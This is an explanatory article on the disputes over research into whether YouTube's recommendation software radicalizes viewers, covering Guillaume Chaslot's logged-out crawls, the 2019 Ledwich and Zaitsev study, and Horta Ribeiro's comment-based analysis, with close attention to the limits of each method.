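# Disputes over Guillaume Chaslot's Method and Research on YouTube Radicalization

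## Chaslot's anonymous crawls and YouTube's objections

YouTube, which Google owns, uses software to suggest videos to each visitor. Since about 2016, journalists, academics and former employees have argued over whether those suggestions gradually lead people from mild videos to extreme ones, a supposed process that critics call a radicalization pathway or, more loosely, a rabbit hole. Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on the software, did much to start the argument. He wrote a program that collected YouTube's suggestions without any viewing history, and he concluded that the site promoted divisive and conspiratorial videos. YouTube rejected his research. In 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev collected recommendations in a similar way and reached the opposite conclusion, so the dispute is about the method as well as the company.

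### How YouTube recommends videos

A recommendation is a video that the software suggests on the home page or in the "Up next" list beside the current video. With autoplay on, the top video in that list starts automatically. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70 percent of the billion hours people spend on the site each day.

YouTube's recommendation software works largely by comparing viewers. The company explained in 2021 that if people who like certain tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the software may recommend jazz to a tennis fan who has never watched any. YouTube measured success early on by clicks. In 2012 it added watch time, because a misleading title can attract clicks to a video that nobody wants to finish. Later it added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and a model that predicts the ratings of people who don't answer. It also counts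 likes, dislikes and shares.

YouTube says it personalizes recommendations using signals that include a user's watch and search history, channel subscriptions, location, language and time of day. Private browsing keeps a visitor's history out of the calculation, but YouTube still has their approximate location, the video they are watching and data on everyone else's behavior. A visitor with no history therefore gets default recommendations based mostly on other people's habits.

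### Chaslot's program

Chaslot wrote his computer science doctorate on the game of Go and then took a job at YouTube. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, dates his work on recommendations to 2010, while MIT Technology Review places him at YouTube in 2011 and at Google until 2013. By his account, he noticed that the software was promoting flat-earth and anti-vaccine videos and proposed tools that would show people a wider range. He says his manager told him this was a bad idea, and that he carried on anyway and lost his job. Neither company addressed that story when MIT Technology Review asked about it. YouTube's aims at the time are less disputed. "Total watch time was what we went for," Chaslot told the journalist Mathew Ingram (2018), in *Spotlight on fake news and disinformation turns toward YouTube*, and the date YouTube gives for adopting watch time fits the period he worked there.

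Chaslot began recording recommendations in 2016 and later published the results on a website, AlgoTransparency. His program searches YouTube for a seed phrase, such as a candidate's name or "is the earth flat or round". It opens the top results, reads the "Up next" list beside each one, opens the first few videos on that list, and repeats the process for a fixed number of layers. Then it counts how often each video came up and prints the 50 most frequent. Anyone can run the code and, following the instructions in *Exploring YouTube recommendations*, by pnbt, choose how many search results to start from and how many recommendations to follow at each step. According to AlgoTransparency, its searches use an account with no viewing history, which in practice makes this a logged-out, or anonymous, crawl.

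The program's settings can weight its results toward videos many clicks from the start. During the 2017 French presidential election, it searched daily for each of the 11 candidates and followed the top three recommendations through six layers, according to the project's own account in MediaShift (2017). From a single starting video, this produces 3 recommendations in the first layer, 9 in the second, and 729 in the sixth, out of 1,092 across all six. If the program counts each recommendation once, about two thirds of those it counts are six clicks from the start, and a viewer would reach them only by following six recommendations in a row.

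The French crawl gathered 1,542 videos between March 27 and April 10. Three candidates, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Marine Le Pen and François Asselineau, accounted for nearly 60 percent of the candidate names in the titles, though Asselineau was polling below 1 percent. Anyone can repeat a count of names in titles, but it cannot distinguish a video that praises Le Pen from one that attacks her.

The American crawl, which made Chaslot known, required people to judge which candidate each video favored. Between August and November 2016 he collected about 8,000 videos from "Up next" lists, half from chains that began with a search for "Trump" and half from chains that began with "Clinton". In a post quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), he wrote that more than 80 percent of the recommended videos favored Trump, whichever name the program had searched for.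 In the quoted passage he gives no rule for what counted as favorable and does not name who sorted the videos. Guardian reporters later went through the videos and found them six times as likely to be hostile to Clinton as to Trump. Many contained invented stories about her health or crimes. A six-to-one ratio is about 86 percent, which roughly agrees with Chaslot's figure.

Neither tally explains why the videos were recommended. If most of the popular election videos that autumn favored Trump, software that simply recommended popular videos would have produced the same lopsided list. Showing that the software added to the imbalance requires a baseline, which Chaslot offered for some topics. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *YouTube recommends alternative facts* (2017) reports that 70 percent of the videos recommended after one on climate change called it a hoax, compared with 25 percent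 of the first twenty Google results for the question of whether global warming is real. For the question about the shape of the earth, 90 percent of the recommended videos said it was flat. These gaps are striking, but Google searches the whole web, and the videos available on a subject can differ greatly from the web pages. YouTube says that people upload far more videos claiming the earth is flat than videos claiming it is round. A crawl that begins with that question will find many flat-earth videos under almost any ranking.

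### From crawl counts to viewers

The crawl count is the number of times the program encounters a video on its own path through the site. An impression is one showing of a recommendation to a real viewer, and only YouTube has the true number of impressions. A crawl provides no evidence about whether viewers then click, watch the video or change their views.

Chaslot has been careful about these distinctions only some of the time. Speaking to MIT Technology Review, he imagined a video about the Parkland school shooting with 2.5 million views. YouTube might have recommended it 50 million times to get those views, or 500,000 times, with the rest of the views coming from ordinary sharing. "That's a world of difference," he said, and outsiders had no way to tell which had happened.

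Yet on February 25, 2018 he wrote on Twitter that the algorithm he had worked on had recommended the videos of Alex Jones, the American conspiracy theorist, more than 15 billion times. Jones's channel was the most recommended in Chaslot's 2016 sample, according to Mediaite's *Ex-Google Engineer*. But the sample was far too small to reach 15 billion by counting, so Chaslot presumably multiplied a share of recommendations by some estimate of YouTube's traffic. He gave neither figure in the tweet, nor the period they covered. He had left Google about five years earlier, so the total did not come from an internal dashboard. The order of magnitude may well be right, given how many suggestions YouTube displays in a day, but the total is much weaker evidence than the ranking behind it. He also wrote that the recommendations had gone to "some of the most vulnerable people in the nation", but his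 program had no viewing history and could not observe who received them.

Megan Brown, a New York University researcher who has studied the recommendations of real users, told The Markup that bots with no history can reveal something about YouTube's default settings, but that people do not encounter recommendations that way in daily life. Later researchers, including Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, have tested how much logging in changes the results.

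### YouTube's objections and the replies

While the Guardian was preparing its February 2018 story on the 2016 crawl, Google said that it "strongly disagreed" with the research. Chaslot told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that year that representatives of Google and YouTube had criticized his methodology, tried to talk the newspaper out of running the story and promised a blog post refuting him. More than a year later, no such post had appeared. In the meantime, Google had changed its tone and thanked the Guardian for its work, after Senator Mark Warner voiced concern about what YouTube was promoting. Without the post, outsiders had no detailed version of the company's criticisms to test, though its absence does not prove Chaslot right, since the baseline problem remains. Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube now show your work* complained at the end of 2019 that YouTube habitually responded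 to unwelcome studies by faulting the method and promising vaguely that it was working on the problem.

YouTube also objected that Chaslot's knowledge was out of date. A spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the system had "changed substantially" and no longer worked as it had five years before, when he was an employee. She said it now considered viewers' satisfaction as well as how long they watched. This is a fair criticism of his inside testimony, but it does little to undermine the crawls, which recorded what YouTube was recommending in 2016 and 2017, well after he had left.

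Chaslot had long argued that conspiracy videos suit a system built on watch time, because a person who believes that everyone else is lying will stay on YouTube. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, disputed this in March 2019. He told the New York Times that extreme content was "not something that has a disproportionate effect in terms of watch time", as TheWrap reported, and that it earned little because advertisers avoid it. He also argued that the software offers a range of videos and leaves the choice to the viewer.

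Chaslot replied in a paper with two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). They point out that Mark Zuckerberg had said extreme content does raise engagement on social media, that YouTube had never fully explained what it weighs besides viewing time, and that people offered a range of content tend to pick what they already agree with. Zuckerberg's statement is weak evidence about YouTube, since he runs a different platform. YouTube has since offered some evidence for Mohan's view. It reported that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than others.

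These positions conflict less than they appear to. Mohan and his colleagues describe averages across all viewers, while Chaslot's account requires only that a minority watch for hours. That can happen even if a type of video bores most people. YouTube could settle the point by publishing how watch time is distributed among viewers of such videos, which the averages it has released do not show.

### The 2019 change and an outside test

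On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures, flat-earth claims or false accounts of the September 11 attacks. It would also recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. YouTube wrote that the change would affect less than 1 percent of the videos on the site and would begin with a very small set in the United States. The videos stayed available in search and to subscribers. Chaslot welcomed the news and predicted, according to HEXUS, that it would "save thousands". His project, AlgoTransparency, claimed part of the credit in *Our impact*.

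YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported in June that views of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent in the United States. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70 percent drop, but in watch time rather than views, and only from recommendations of channels to which the viewer did not subscribe. This figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with the start of the policy in January. To identify borderline content, up to nine outside evaluators rate each sample video, and software extends their judgments to the rest of the site. CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020) objected that YouTube gave no exact numbers with the percentage. Without them, readers cannot calculate how many hours of such viewing remained, although YouTube did say that all borderline content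 accounted for a fraction of 1 percent of what Americans watch.

Faddoul and colleagues tried to check these claims from outside YouTube. Instead of starting with search phrases, as the 2016 crawl had, they started with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels and followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels. They kept a cluster devoted to news and information, which came to 1,146 channels after some additions by hand. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program took the newest video from each channel and recorded its first 20 recommendations, using an American internet address and no cookies. The program went only one step from each video, so long chains of recommendations no longer affected the results as they had in the earlier crawls. The researchers analyzed more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months.

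In April 2019, Chaslot claimed from his daily monitoring that the video YouTube recommended from the most channels after the release of the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, came from Russia Today, the state-funded broadcaster. Daring Fireball's *YouTube Gamed Into Recommending Russian Propaganda on Mueller Report* (2019) quotes him as saying that 236 channels had led to the video and that YouTube had recommended it more than half a million times. His monitoring collected one list per channel per day, so a video that appeared in every list from 236 channels for a week would be counted 1,652 times. The half million can therefore only be an estimate of impressions, unlike the 236 channels, which he observed.

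Because 8 million recommendations were too many to review by hand, the researchers trained a classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. Broadly, a video counted as conspiratorial if its main thesis explained events as secret plots, contradicted scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and was unfalsifiable. The classifier combines scores for the transcript, the title with its description and tags, the wording of the top 200 comments, and the tone of those comments, but does not analyze the images. In a test on 340 new videos, a human annotator agreed with 78 percent of the classifier's flags, and it caught 86 percent of the videos the annotator had marked as conspiratorial. It sometimes misclassified videos that debunk conspiracy theories. To account for false positives, the researchers weighted each flagged video by the probability that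 the flag was correct.

At the end of 2018, conspiracy videos made up almost 10 percent of the recommendations. Their share began to fall in April 2019, reached 3 percent around the start of June, and then partly recovered. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, a sensible attempt to estimate impressions from crawl counts. The weighted share peaked at about 6 percent, and by early 2020 it was only 40 percent lower than when YouTube announced its measures.

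The 40 percent and 70 percent figures are compatible because they measure different things. YouTube measured how long its actual users watched content its evaluators labeled borderline, while the crawl measured how often conspiracy videos appeared beside news videos for a visitor with no history. Faddoul and colleagues call the company's announcements mostly consistent with their data and write that YouTube significantly reduced such recommendations. Chaslot's co-authorship deserves some weight because it shows that his method could produce a result favorable to YouTube.

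The paper acknowledges the limits of collecting recommendations while logged out. People with a history of watching conspiracy videos will get more of them than the crawl recorded, and the researchers could not tell whether personalized recommendations had improved at the same pace as the default ones. They write that radicalization is a more complex problem than an analysis of default recommendations can cover. They did find that a conspiracy video was more likely than other videos to lead to another one, and that this tendency weakened over the period. Without personalization, however, this finding describes a link between videos, and the researchers do not present it as a record of anyone's radicalization.

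They also found that the clean-up was selective. YouTube now rarely recommended flat-earth, miracle-cure and September 11 videos, the three kinds it had named publicly, but it still recommended videos about QAnon, the theory of a secret cabal inside the American government. They saw no recommendations for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although the site hosted many. Chaslot said much the same in The Next Web's *Algorithm researcher says 'lying on YouTube is still a profitable business'* (March 2020). He said the changes had left little false news about the virus in English, which he called "a radical change". He was less happy with French-language videos, where a man who said that the virus was man-made had drawn nearly a million views in a few days.

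By the American election of November 2020, Fox News had taken the top place in Chaslot's data that Jones once held. In a New York Times story, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *YouTube cut down misinformation — then it boosted Fox News*, he and Faddoul reported on 300,000 recommendations collected over three weeks from 800 news-related channels. Fox News received 10 percent of the recommendations beside election videos, and far fewer fringe channels appeared than in 2016. YouTube counts Fox News among its authoritative sources. Faddoul and colleagues had listed it among five channels that together produced a quarter of all conspiratorial recommendations after the 2019 change. But their classifier draws 64 percent of its weight from the comments under a video, so some of that result may reflect what Fox's viewers wrote rather than what its presenters said.

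## The 2019 study that said YouTube steers viewers away from extremism

A year before Fox News reached the top of Chaslot's data, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev had found in another logged-out crawl that YouTube's recommendations favored the channel. In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), they wrote that the software "actively discourages" viewers from visiting radicalizing content. Ledwich is a software engineer in Brisbane. Zaitsev was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's School of Information, where Faddoul and Farid also worked.

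Ledwich and Zaitsev mainly targeted two pieces in the New York Times. One was Kevin Roose's 2019 article about Caleb Cain, a young man who described falling into the far right through YouTube. The other was *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci that did more than anything else to popularize the idea that YouTube radicalizes viewers. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to offer her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a new account, she soon got left-wing conspiracy videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She gave no counts, and *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris 2018), a sympathetic article in Fortune, still called the exercise "unscientific". Ledwich and Zaitsev wanted numbers in place of such impressions.

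### Channels and labels

They looked for channels with more than 10,000 subscribers that devoted more than 30 percent of their content to American politics, cultural news or cultural commentary. A smaller channel could qualify if it averaged over 10,000 views a month. They started from existing lists, including those from earlier academic studies, and then followed YouTube's own recommendations until they found no new channels that qualified. The total is "nearly 800" in the abstract and 816 in the description of the method, while the trade publication Tubefilter reported 768 channels and more than 23 million recommendations. The two exact channel counts differ by about 6 percent, too little to account for the main results.

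Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer spent an average of more than 60 hours each watching the channels to label them. They had 18 labels, could give a channel up to four, and kept a label only if a majority agreed on it. "White Identitarian" meant channels that take pride in the superiority of "whites" and Western civilization, such as Richard Spencer's. "Anti-SJW" meant channels that mostly criticize social justice activism, and that group included the podcaster Joe Rogan. "Partisan Right" included Fox News. For the analysis, they merged the labels into about a dozen groups.

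Some of these decisions are debatable. The definition of a conspiracy theory covers the faked moon landing and QAnon, but also the claim that Trump colluded with Russia to win the election. The three labelers often disagreed on a few labels, including "Provocateur" and "Revolutionary", and the authors suggest that people hesitated to apply such harsh terms and chose milder ones. That would make the sample look less extreme than it was. White Identitarian and Conspiracy, the two labels that matter most for the argument, are not among the low-agreement labels they discuss. The authors acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective and published their data so that others could correct them.

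### The impressions formula

Every day, a program visited videos from these channels without any viewing history and recorded the recommendations beside them. Ledwich and Zaitsev then estimated how many times real viewers had seen each recommendation:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × A's views × 10

They multiply by 10 because they assume that each view of a video displays its top ten recommendations. Suppose the program has collected 20 recommendations beside video A, and 3 of them, or 15 percent, lead to channel B. If A has 100,000 views, its viewers saw an estimated 1,000,000 recommendations, of which 150,000 led to B.

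The calculation can be wrong because it applies the 15 percent, which was measured for a visitor with no history, to all 100,000 views, including those from people whose recommendations YouTube had personalized. If half of those views came from fans of channel B, and B's videos filled 40 percent of the fans' lists, the fans alone would have had 200,000 impressions of B, and the total would be 275,000. Personalization could also make the estimate too high. Faddoul and colleagues have a similar problem because they weight their logged-out recommendations by the views of the source video.

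The 2019 study improves on Chaslot's 2016 crawl in one respect, because it has a baseline. Ledwich and Zaitsev compare the recommendation impressions that each group of channels sends to other groups with those it receives. If YouTube recommended every group in proportion to its views, the two numbers would be equal. A group that receives fewer impressions than it sends is therefore recommended less than it would be if recommendations were proportional to views. Chaslot's count of pro-Trump videos allowed no such comparison. The baseline isn't neutral, though, because past recommendations helped to produce the views.

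### Four claims and four verdicts

The study reduced the case against YouTube to four claims and checked each against the data, rating one "partially supported" and three "not supported".

The data partially supported the claim that recommendations keep viewers of radical content in a bubble. Recommendations did lead back to the same group for most groups, but the clearest bubble was around center and left mainstream media, whose viewers the claim was least concerned with. Of the recommendations beside this media, 51 percent led to the same group, 18.2 percent to Partisan Left channels and 11 percent to Partisan Right ones. Conspiracy and White Identitarian channels had very low percentages of recommendations to their own group.

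The second claim was that the algorithm prefers right-wing content. Recommendations mainly favored established media over independent YouTubers, on both the left and the right. Conspiracy videos sent 5.5 million more recommendations to Partisan Right videos than they got back. Social Justice channels, on the left, sent 5.2 million more a day to center and left mainstream media than they received. The Partisan Right group did well overall, mostly because of Fox News. The favored groups already had the biggest audiences. Center and left mainstream media had 22 million views a day, compared with 5.6 million for Anti-SJW channels, the largest group outside the mainstream.

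The third claim, and the most important for this dispute, was that YouTube exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek. In the crawl, almost no recommendations from any group led to White Identitarian or Conspiracy channels. Someone who started on a White Identitarian video mostly got suggestions for Partisan Right, Partisan Left and mainstream channels. There were nearly as many White Identitarian channels (37) as Libertarian ones, but they had only a third of the views.

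These are strong results for a visitor with no history, but they don't explain where conspiracy channels got their viewers. Those channels had twice the views of White Identitarian ones although, according to the crawl, they gained essentially nothing from recommendations. Their viewers may have subscribed, searched or followed links from other sites, which would fit the demand explanation, that people watch such videos because they seek them out. Or YouTube may have recommended the videos to people with a suitable history, which the crawl could not detect. The study's data can't distinguish between these possibilities, which have opposite implications for YouTube's responsibility.

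The last claim was that YouTube leads viewers of mainstream and center-left channels to the extreme right, the supposed radicalization pathway. The paper answers that the right-wing channel that gained most was Fox News, which received more than half of the recommendations in the Partisan Right group. Few people would call Fox News extreme right, but the claim as worded also covers "content that aims to disparage left-wing or centrist narratives", and the paper defines a Partisan Right channel as one that criticizes only Democrats. Under that part of the claim's wording, the traffic to Fox News would support the claim.

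Labeling whole channels also affects the results. Faddoul and colleagues scored individual videos, so they counted a conspiratorial Fox News video as conspiratorial, while Ledwich and Zaitsev would count it as Partisan Right. Ledwich and Zaitsev put Russia Today, whose video on the Mueller report alarmed Chaslot in April 2019, in their "Unclassified" group with the lecture channel TED. The same recommendations could therefore yield quite different amounts of conspiracy content under the two schemes.

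### Stronger in the abstract than in the limitations

The abstract's statement, "We refute the popular radicalization claims," is stronger than the summary table, where three of the claims are marked "not supported". The difference matters, since a study can fail to support a claim simply by lacking the data to test it. All the claims except the one about a preference for right-wing content concern how recommendations influence viewers, and the crawl did not track any viewers.

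The authors name anonymity as the study's main limitation. They write that they could not collect recommendations from individual accounts, and that they had informally observed suggestions becoming more specific after each video watched. Elsewhere they write that a person's viewing history determines whether the algorithm will recommend more extreme content. If so, a crawler without a history is poorly suited to measuring how often it does. They nevertheless conclude that YouTube is more likely to steer people away from extremism than toward it.

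On Twitter, Ledwich went further, writing that the algorithm "has a deradicalizing influence". Tubefilter reported that Zaitsev told the newsletter FFWD, "We don't really claim that it does deradicalize." In her view, they were saying only that it was a leap to claim that YouTube radicalizes people. She later disputed FFWD's description of this as distancing herself from Ledwich. Her claim is more defensible than his, but it is weaker than the abstract of the paper she co-wrote.

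### What the critics objected to

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying the subject with his students, objected to more than the lack of a logged-in user. He wrote that a study of radicalization needs some model of how a user behaves over time, and this one had none. It also left out the home page, since a visitor with no history has no personalized home page to examine. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he concluded. He and his students had decided that outside researchers have no good way to study radicalization quantitatively, and that YouTube itself could do so only in a very limited way.

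Roose wrote that understanding the process requires "personalized, logged-in, longitudinal data", because that is how people experience YouTube. Tufekci tweeted, "LOL to anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in," as Quartz reported.

The most useful response was *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, by the programmer Sancho McCann. He considered the data valuable and rewrote the abstract, keeping most of its wording, to say that they showed YouTube discourages "new and anonymous viewers" from visiting extremist content. He objected that the authors had extended a finding about newcomers to the whole algorithm, although recommendation algorithms are meant to fit the individual.

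One critic, Tubefilter, wrongly claimed that the algorithm was "literally incapable" of introducing an anonymous user to increasingly radical content. Default recommendations can lead to extreme videos if enough other people watch them in sequence. Researchers writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, argue from their own study of channel recommendations that even algorithms without personalization can learn to promote extremist content. Chaslot's method depends on unpersonalized recommendations being able to do this.

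### The authors' replies

Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated the objection about logging in. They wrote that they did not expect a "drastic difference", because it would make little sense for YouTube to build such a complex system and then apply vastly different criteria to anonymous users, and they cited a paper by YouTube's engineers in support. McCann pointed out that the engineers' paper describes personalized recommendations, which take account of a user's watch history, demographics, time and location. They also confused criteria with inputs, since the same rules will produce different lists for someone who has watched a hundred conspiracy videos and someone who has watched none. A later study, reported by Medical Xpress (2023), found that watch history significantly changes what YouTube recommends.

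In a post addressed to Narayanan, the authors also offered "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists, who were complaining that the algorithm sent their traffic to Fox News. Although creators who lose views have an obvious reason to blame the algorithm, these complaints fit both the crawl and YouTube's announced policy, and they come from people who can see their own channels' statistics.

Ledwich made a better argument in an interview with CJR in January 2020. He said that much of the research on the other side was anonymous too, partly because personalized data are so hard to get. He was right. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, was the academic study that critics of YouTube cited most readily, and it acknowledges that its recommendation data "do not account for personalization". However, this objection does not apply to the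 study's main evidence, a record of comments by real users.

The reply causes the most trouble for Tufekci. Her 2018 essay said there were "first inklings of confirmation" for her suspicion, thanks in part to Chaslot, and cited the preponderance of pro-Trump videos in his 2016 crawl. Like Ledwich and Zaitsev's program, Chaslot's had no viewing history. If nobody can study recommendation algorithms without logging in, his crawl could not have confirmed anything either.

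Quartz complicated the comparison by reporting that Chaslot's site, AlgoTransparency, "uses multiple logins", which seems to conflict with the description of its method as searching from an account with no viewing history. Both descriptions could be true if the site uses several accounts that have never watched anything. Logging in makes little difference to this argument unless the account has a viewing history.

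Tufekci has a partial defense. A crawl that finds extreme videos among the default recommendations proves that YouTube can offer them to someone who has shown no interest in them, while a crawl that finds none doesn't show what YouTube offers people with a viewing history. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one, but only about whether such recommendations happen at all. Tufekci cited Chaslot for a claim about how often they happen, and if missing personalization makes Ledwich and Zaitsev's percentages an unreliable guide to what real viewers see, it makes Chaslot's unreliable too.

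Ledwich's reply does not apply to Roose's article on Cain, which drew on Cain's own viewing record. Narayanan's position is also consistent, since it would rule out both Chaslot's crawl and the newer one as measures of radicalization. The reply doesn't fix the 2019 study either. If both sides used a method that can't capture personalized recommendations, both should claim less. Ledwich and Zaitsev evidently came to think the gap was worth filling. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (2023) cites a 2022 paper in which they and Anton Laukemper revisited the question with personalized recommendations.

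### Why the study does not refute Chaslot's 2016 findings

The two crawls covered different versions of YouTube. Ledwich said his results described the "late 2019 algorithm", and the paper limits its conclusion to the algorithm "at the current state". By then YouTube had spent most of a year demoting conspiracy videos, and Chaslot's own later monitoring with Faddoul and Farid had recorded a fall in such recommendations. YouTube had also deleted some of the most extreme channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev note that a few channels from Ribeiro's "alt-right" list, a white supremacist category, were gone from YouTube but survived on other platforms. If Chaslot was right about 2016 and YouTube then responded, a crawl in late 2019 would probably find few recommendations for extremists, as Ledwich and Zaitsev's did.

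The same result would be expected if Chaslot had been wrong all along. The study has no measurements from before the change, so it can't be used to decide between the two explanations. Later writers have sometimes missed this. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026) cites the paper as suggesting a decline in rabbit-hole effects, but showing a decline would require measurements from both before and after the change. Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) is more careful. It quotes the study in YouTube's favor, acknowledges that such research may not capture the system before 2019, and argues that the present system matters more. That is reasonable for anyone deciding what to do about YouTube now, but it doesn't settle what the software did in 2016.

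The second reason would apply even if both crawls had run on the same day. An algorithm can disfavor extreme videos on balance and still show them to many people. The two largest groups in the study had close to 40 million views a day between them, or nearly 400 million recommendation impressions by the study's formula. If one in a thousand of those led to extreme channels, viewers would see about 400,000 such recommendations a day. Those channels would still count as disadvantaged if their share of views were larger than their share of recommendations. Net flows show which groups gain or lose from recommendations, but any radicalization would occur among the minority of viewers who click.

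Ledwich replied to this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name mark_ledwich. He agreed that people can still criticize YouTube even if it recommends conspiracy videos less often than the videos' view counts would predict, but he disputed the idea that the recommendations themselves cause a radicalization pipeline. He imagined a YouTube that radicalized more people than a site without recommendations would, because some users were sure to click on radical content whenever it appeared. He would attribute that to user demand, not to a manipulative algorithm.

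Ledwich implicitly concedes here that recommendations make a difference, since in his example fewer people would become radicalized without them. Tufekci makes much the same complaint in her essay when she compares YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary food to customers who develop a taste for it. Ledwich and his critics would then agree about what happened but not about whom to blame. They would still disagree about the facts if the people who click were already looking for extreme videos and would have found them anyway. To find out, researchers need to know what viewers watched before they got a recommendation, and whether they came to extreme channels through YouTube's suggestions or some other way.

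## What records of real users show

Researchers can follow real viewers over several years through their public comments. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, used 72 million comments that about 6 million people left on 330,925 videos from 349 channels.

### Commenters who moved to the Alt-right

The researchers sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" (85 channels) is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Alt-lite channels (112) deny being white supremacist but often entertain related ideas. Alt-right channels (84) support fringe aims such as a white ethnostate, and the researchers used growing consumption of them as a proxy for radicalization. The other 68 channels, which served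 as a comparison, belonged to media outlets such as Vox, Wired and Cosmopolitan.

To trace movement, the researchers identified people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in a given period, then looked for their comments in later years. They classed people who later commented on one or two Alt-right videos as lightly exposed, on three to five as mildly exposed, and on six or more as severely exposed.

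Of the people who fitted that description in 2017, about 12 percent had commented on Alt-right videos by 2018. Roughly 8 percent were lightly exposed and 3 to 4 percent mildly or severely. Among people who had commented only on the media channels, about 4 percent were lightly exposed and less than 1 percent mildly or severely. These percentages cover only the users the researchers could track. The full 2017 group had 1.25 million members, and about 60,000 of them, or 5 percent, commented on Alt-right channels.

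The pattern is stronger when Alt-right commenters are traced back to their earlier comments. About 40 percent of those who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web, while the share who came from the media channels never exceeded 6 percent. Most of the movement came from the Alt-lite. Among lightly exposed users in 2018, 23.3 percent had started with Alt-lite channels alone, compared with 7.6 percent for the Intellectual Dark Web alone.

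Yannic Kilcher, who criticized the study in a 45-minute video, suggested that people might wander around YouTube at random and some would end up at the Alt-right. Horta Ribeiro, in *Comments on "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube"* (2019), replied that random wandering would have brought many more people from the media channels, which have by far the larger audience. That is a good answer to Kilcher, but shared tastes could produce the same pattern. A fan of Alt-lite videos is more likely than a Cosmopolitan viewer to enjoy Alt-right ones, and may find them through a search, a friend or a guest appearance. There were also many more Alt-right videos to find from 2016 on, since Alt-right channels had published only a little over 20 percent of their videos before then, compared with nearly 40 percent for the Alt-lite and media channels.

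Comments are an imperfect record of viewing because few viewers write them. The researchers point out that Alt-right channels had nearly one comment for every five views by 2018, but one person can leave dozens. Someone who had watched Alt-right channels for years without commenting would also look like a newcomer when they first commented. Another objection is that people may comment on videos they disagree with. The researchers largely answer this by reading 900 randomly chosen comments, of which only five criticized the video. However, newcomers may argue more than regulars, and the check did not separate the two groups.

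### Why migration does not implicate the algorithm

Because the comments contain no information about recommendations, the researchers ran a separate logged-out crawl between May and July 2019. It collected almost 2.5 million video recommendations and about 14,000 channel recommendations, which are the related channels that YouTube listed on a channel's page. The researchers then simulated a viewer who follows five recommendations at random.

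The simulated viewer started from an Alt-lite channel and came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following channel recommendations. When following video recommendations, it did so about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the simulation ignored the more than 75 percent of recommendations that led outside the sample. The researchers therefore describe Alt-right videos as reachable only through channel recommendations. Horta Ribeiro (2019) conceded in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, a reply to two of his critics, that channel recommendations do not play a big role on YouTube.

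For ordinary "Up next" lists, the crawl found much the same as Ledwich and Zaitsev did later that year. Neither study captured personalized recommendations, and Tubefilter's *This Is Why Researchers Studying Radicalization On YouTube Need To Be Logged In* called both "fatally flawed" as evidence about recommendations for that reason. The crawl also began months after YouTube's January 2019 change, while the migration figures run to 2018. Even a crawl full of Alt-right recommendations could not have explained migration that had already happened under an earlier version of the software.

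Horta Ribeiro wrote in November 2019 that the paper examined whether users had migrated and whether the recommender was responsible, and that it had "very strong evidence" only for the migration. He said the cause might be the algorithm, the kind of people these channels attract, or something in the messages of the milder channels, and added that the paper does not rule out the algorithm. The paper makes a stronger claim, reporting "strong evidence for radicalization among YouTube users". It found that people began commenting on Alt-right videos, which is a reasonable sign of interest but not a measurement of their beliefs.

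### Caleb Cain's viewing history

The best-known individual case is that of Caleb Cain. For the New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), Kevin Roose obtained Cain's entire YouTube history, with more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches going back to 2015. Cain was a liberal who had dropped out of college and was broke and depressed. In late 2014, by his account, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host who also attacked feminism. Over the next two years he moved on to a circle of right-wing entertainers. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than double the number in 2015, many of them while packing boxes in a warehouse. After the election he reached channels run by open white nationalists, although he says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the case for a white ethnostate.

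The log supports Cain's account of what he watched and when, but it is weaker evidence of why he watched it. The decisive recommendation came in late 2014, before the log begins, so his memory is the only evidence for it. The log lists videos and searches, which doesn't establish which of the videos YouTube had suggested. In 2018, however, YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who imitated the style of the right, including Natalie Wynn, known as ContraPoints, and their videos helped talk him out of his views.

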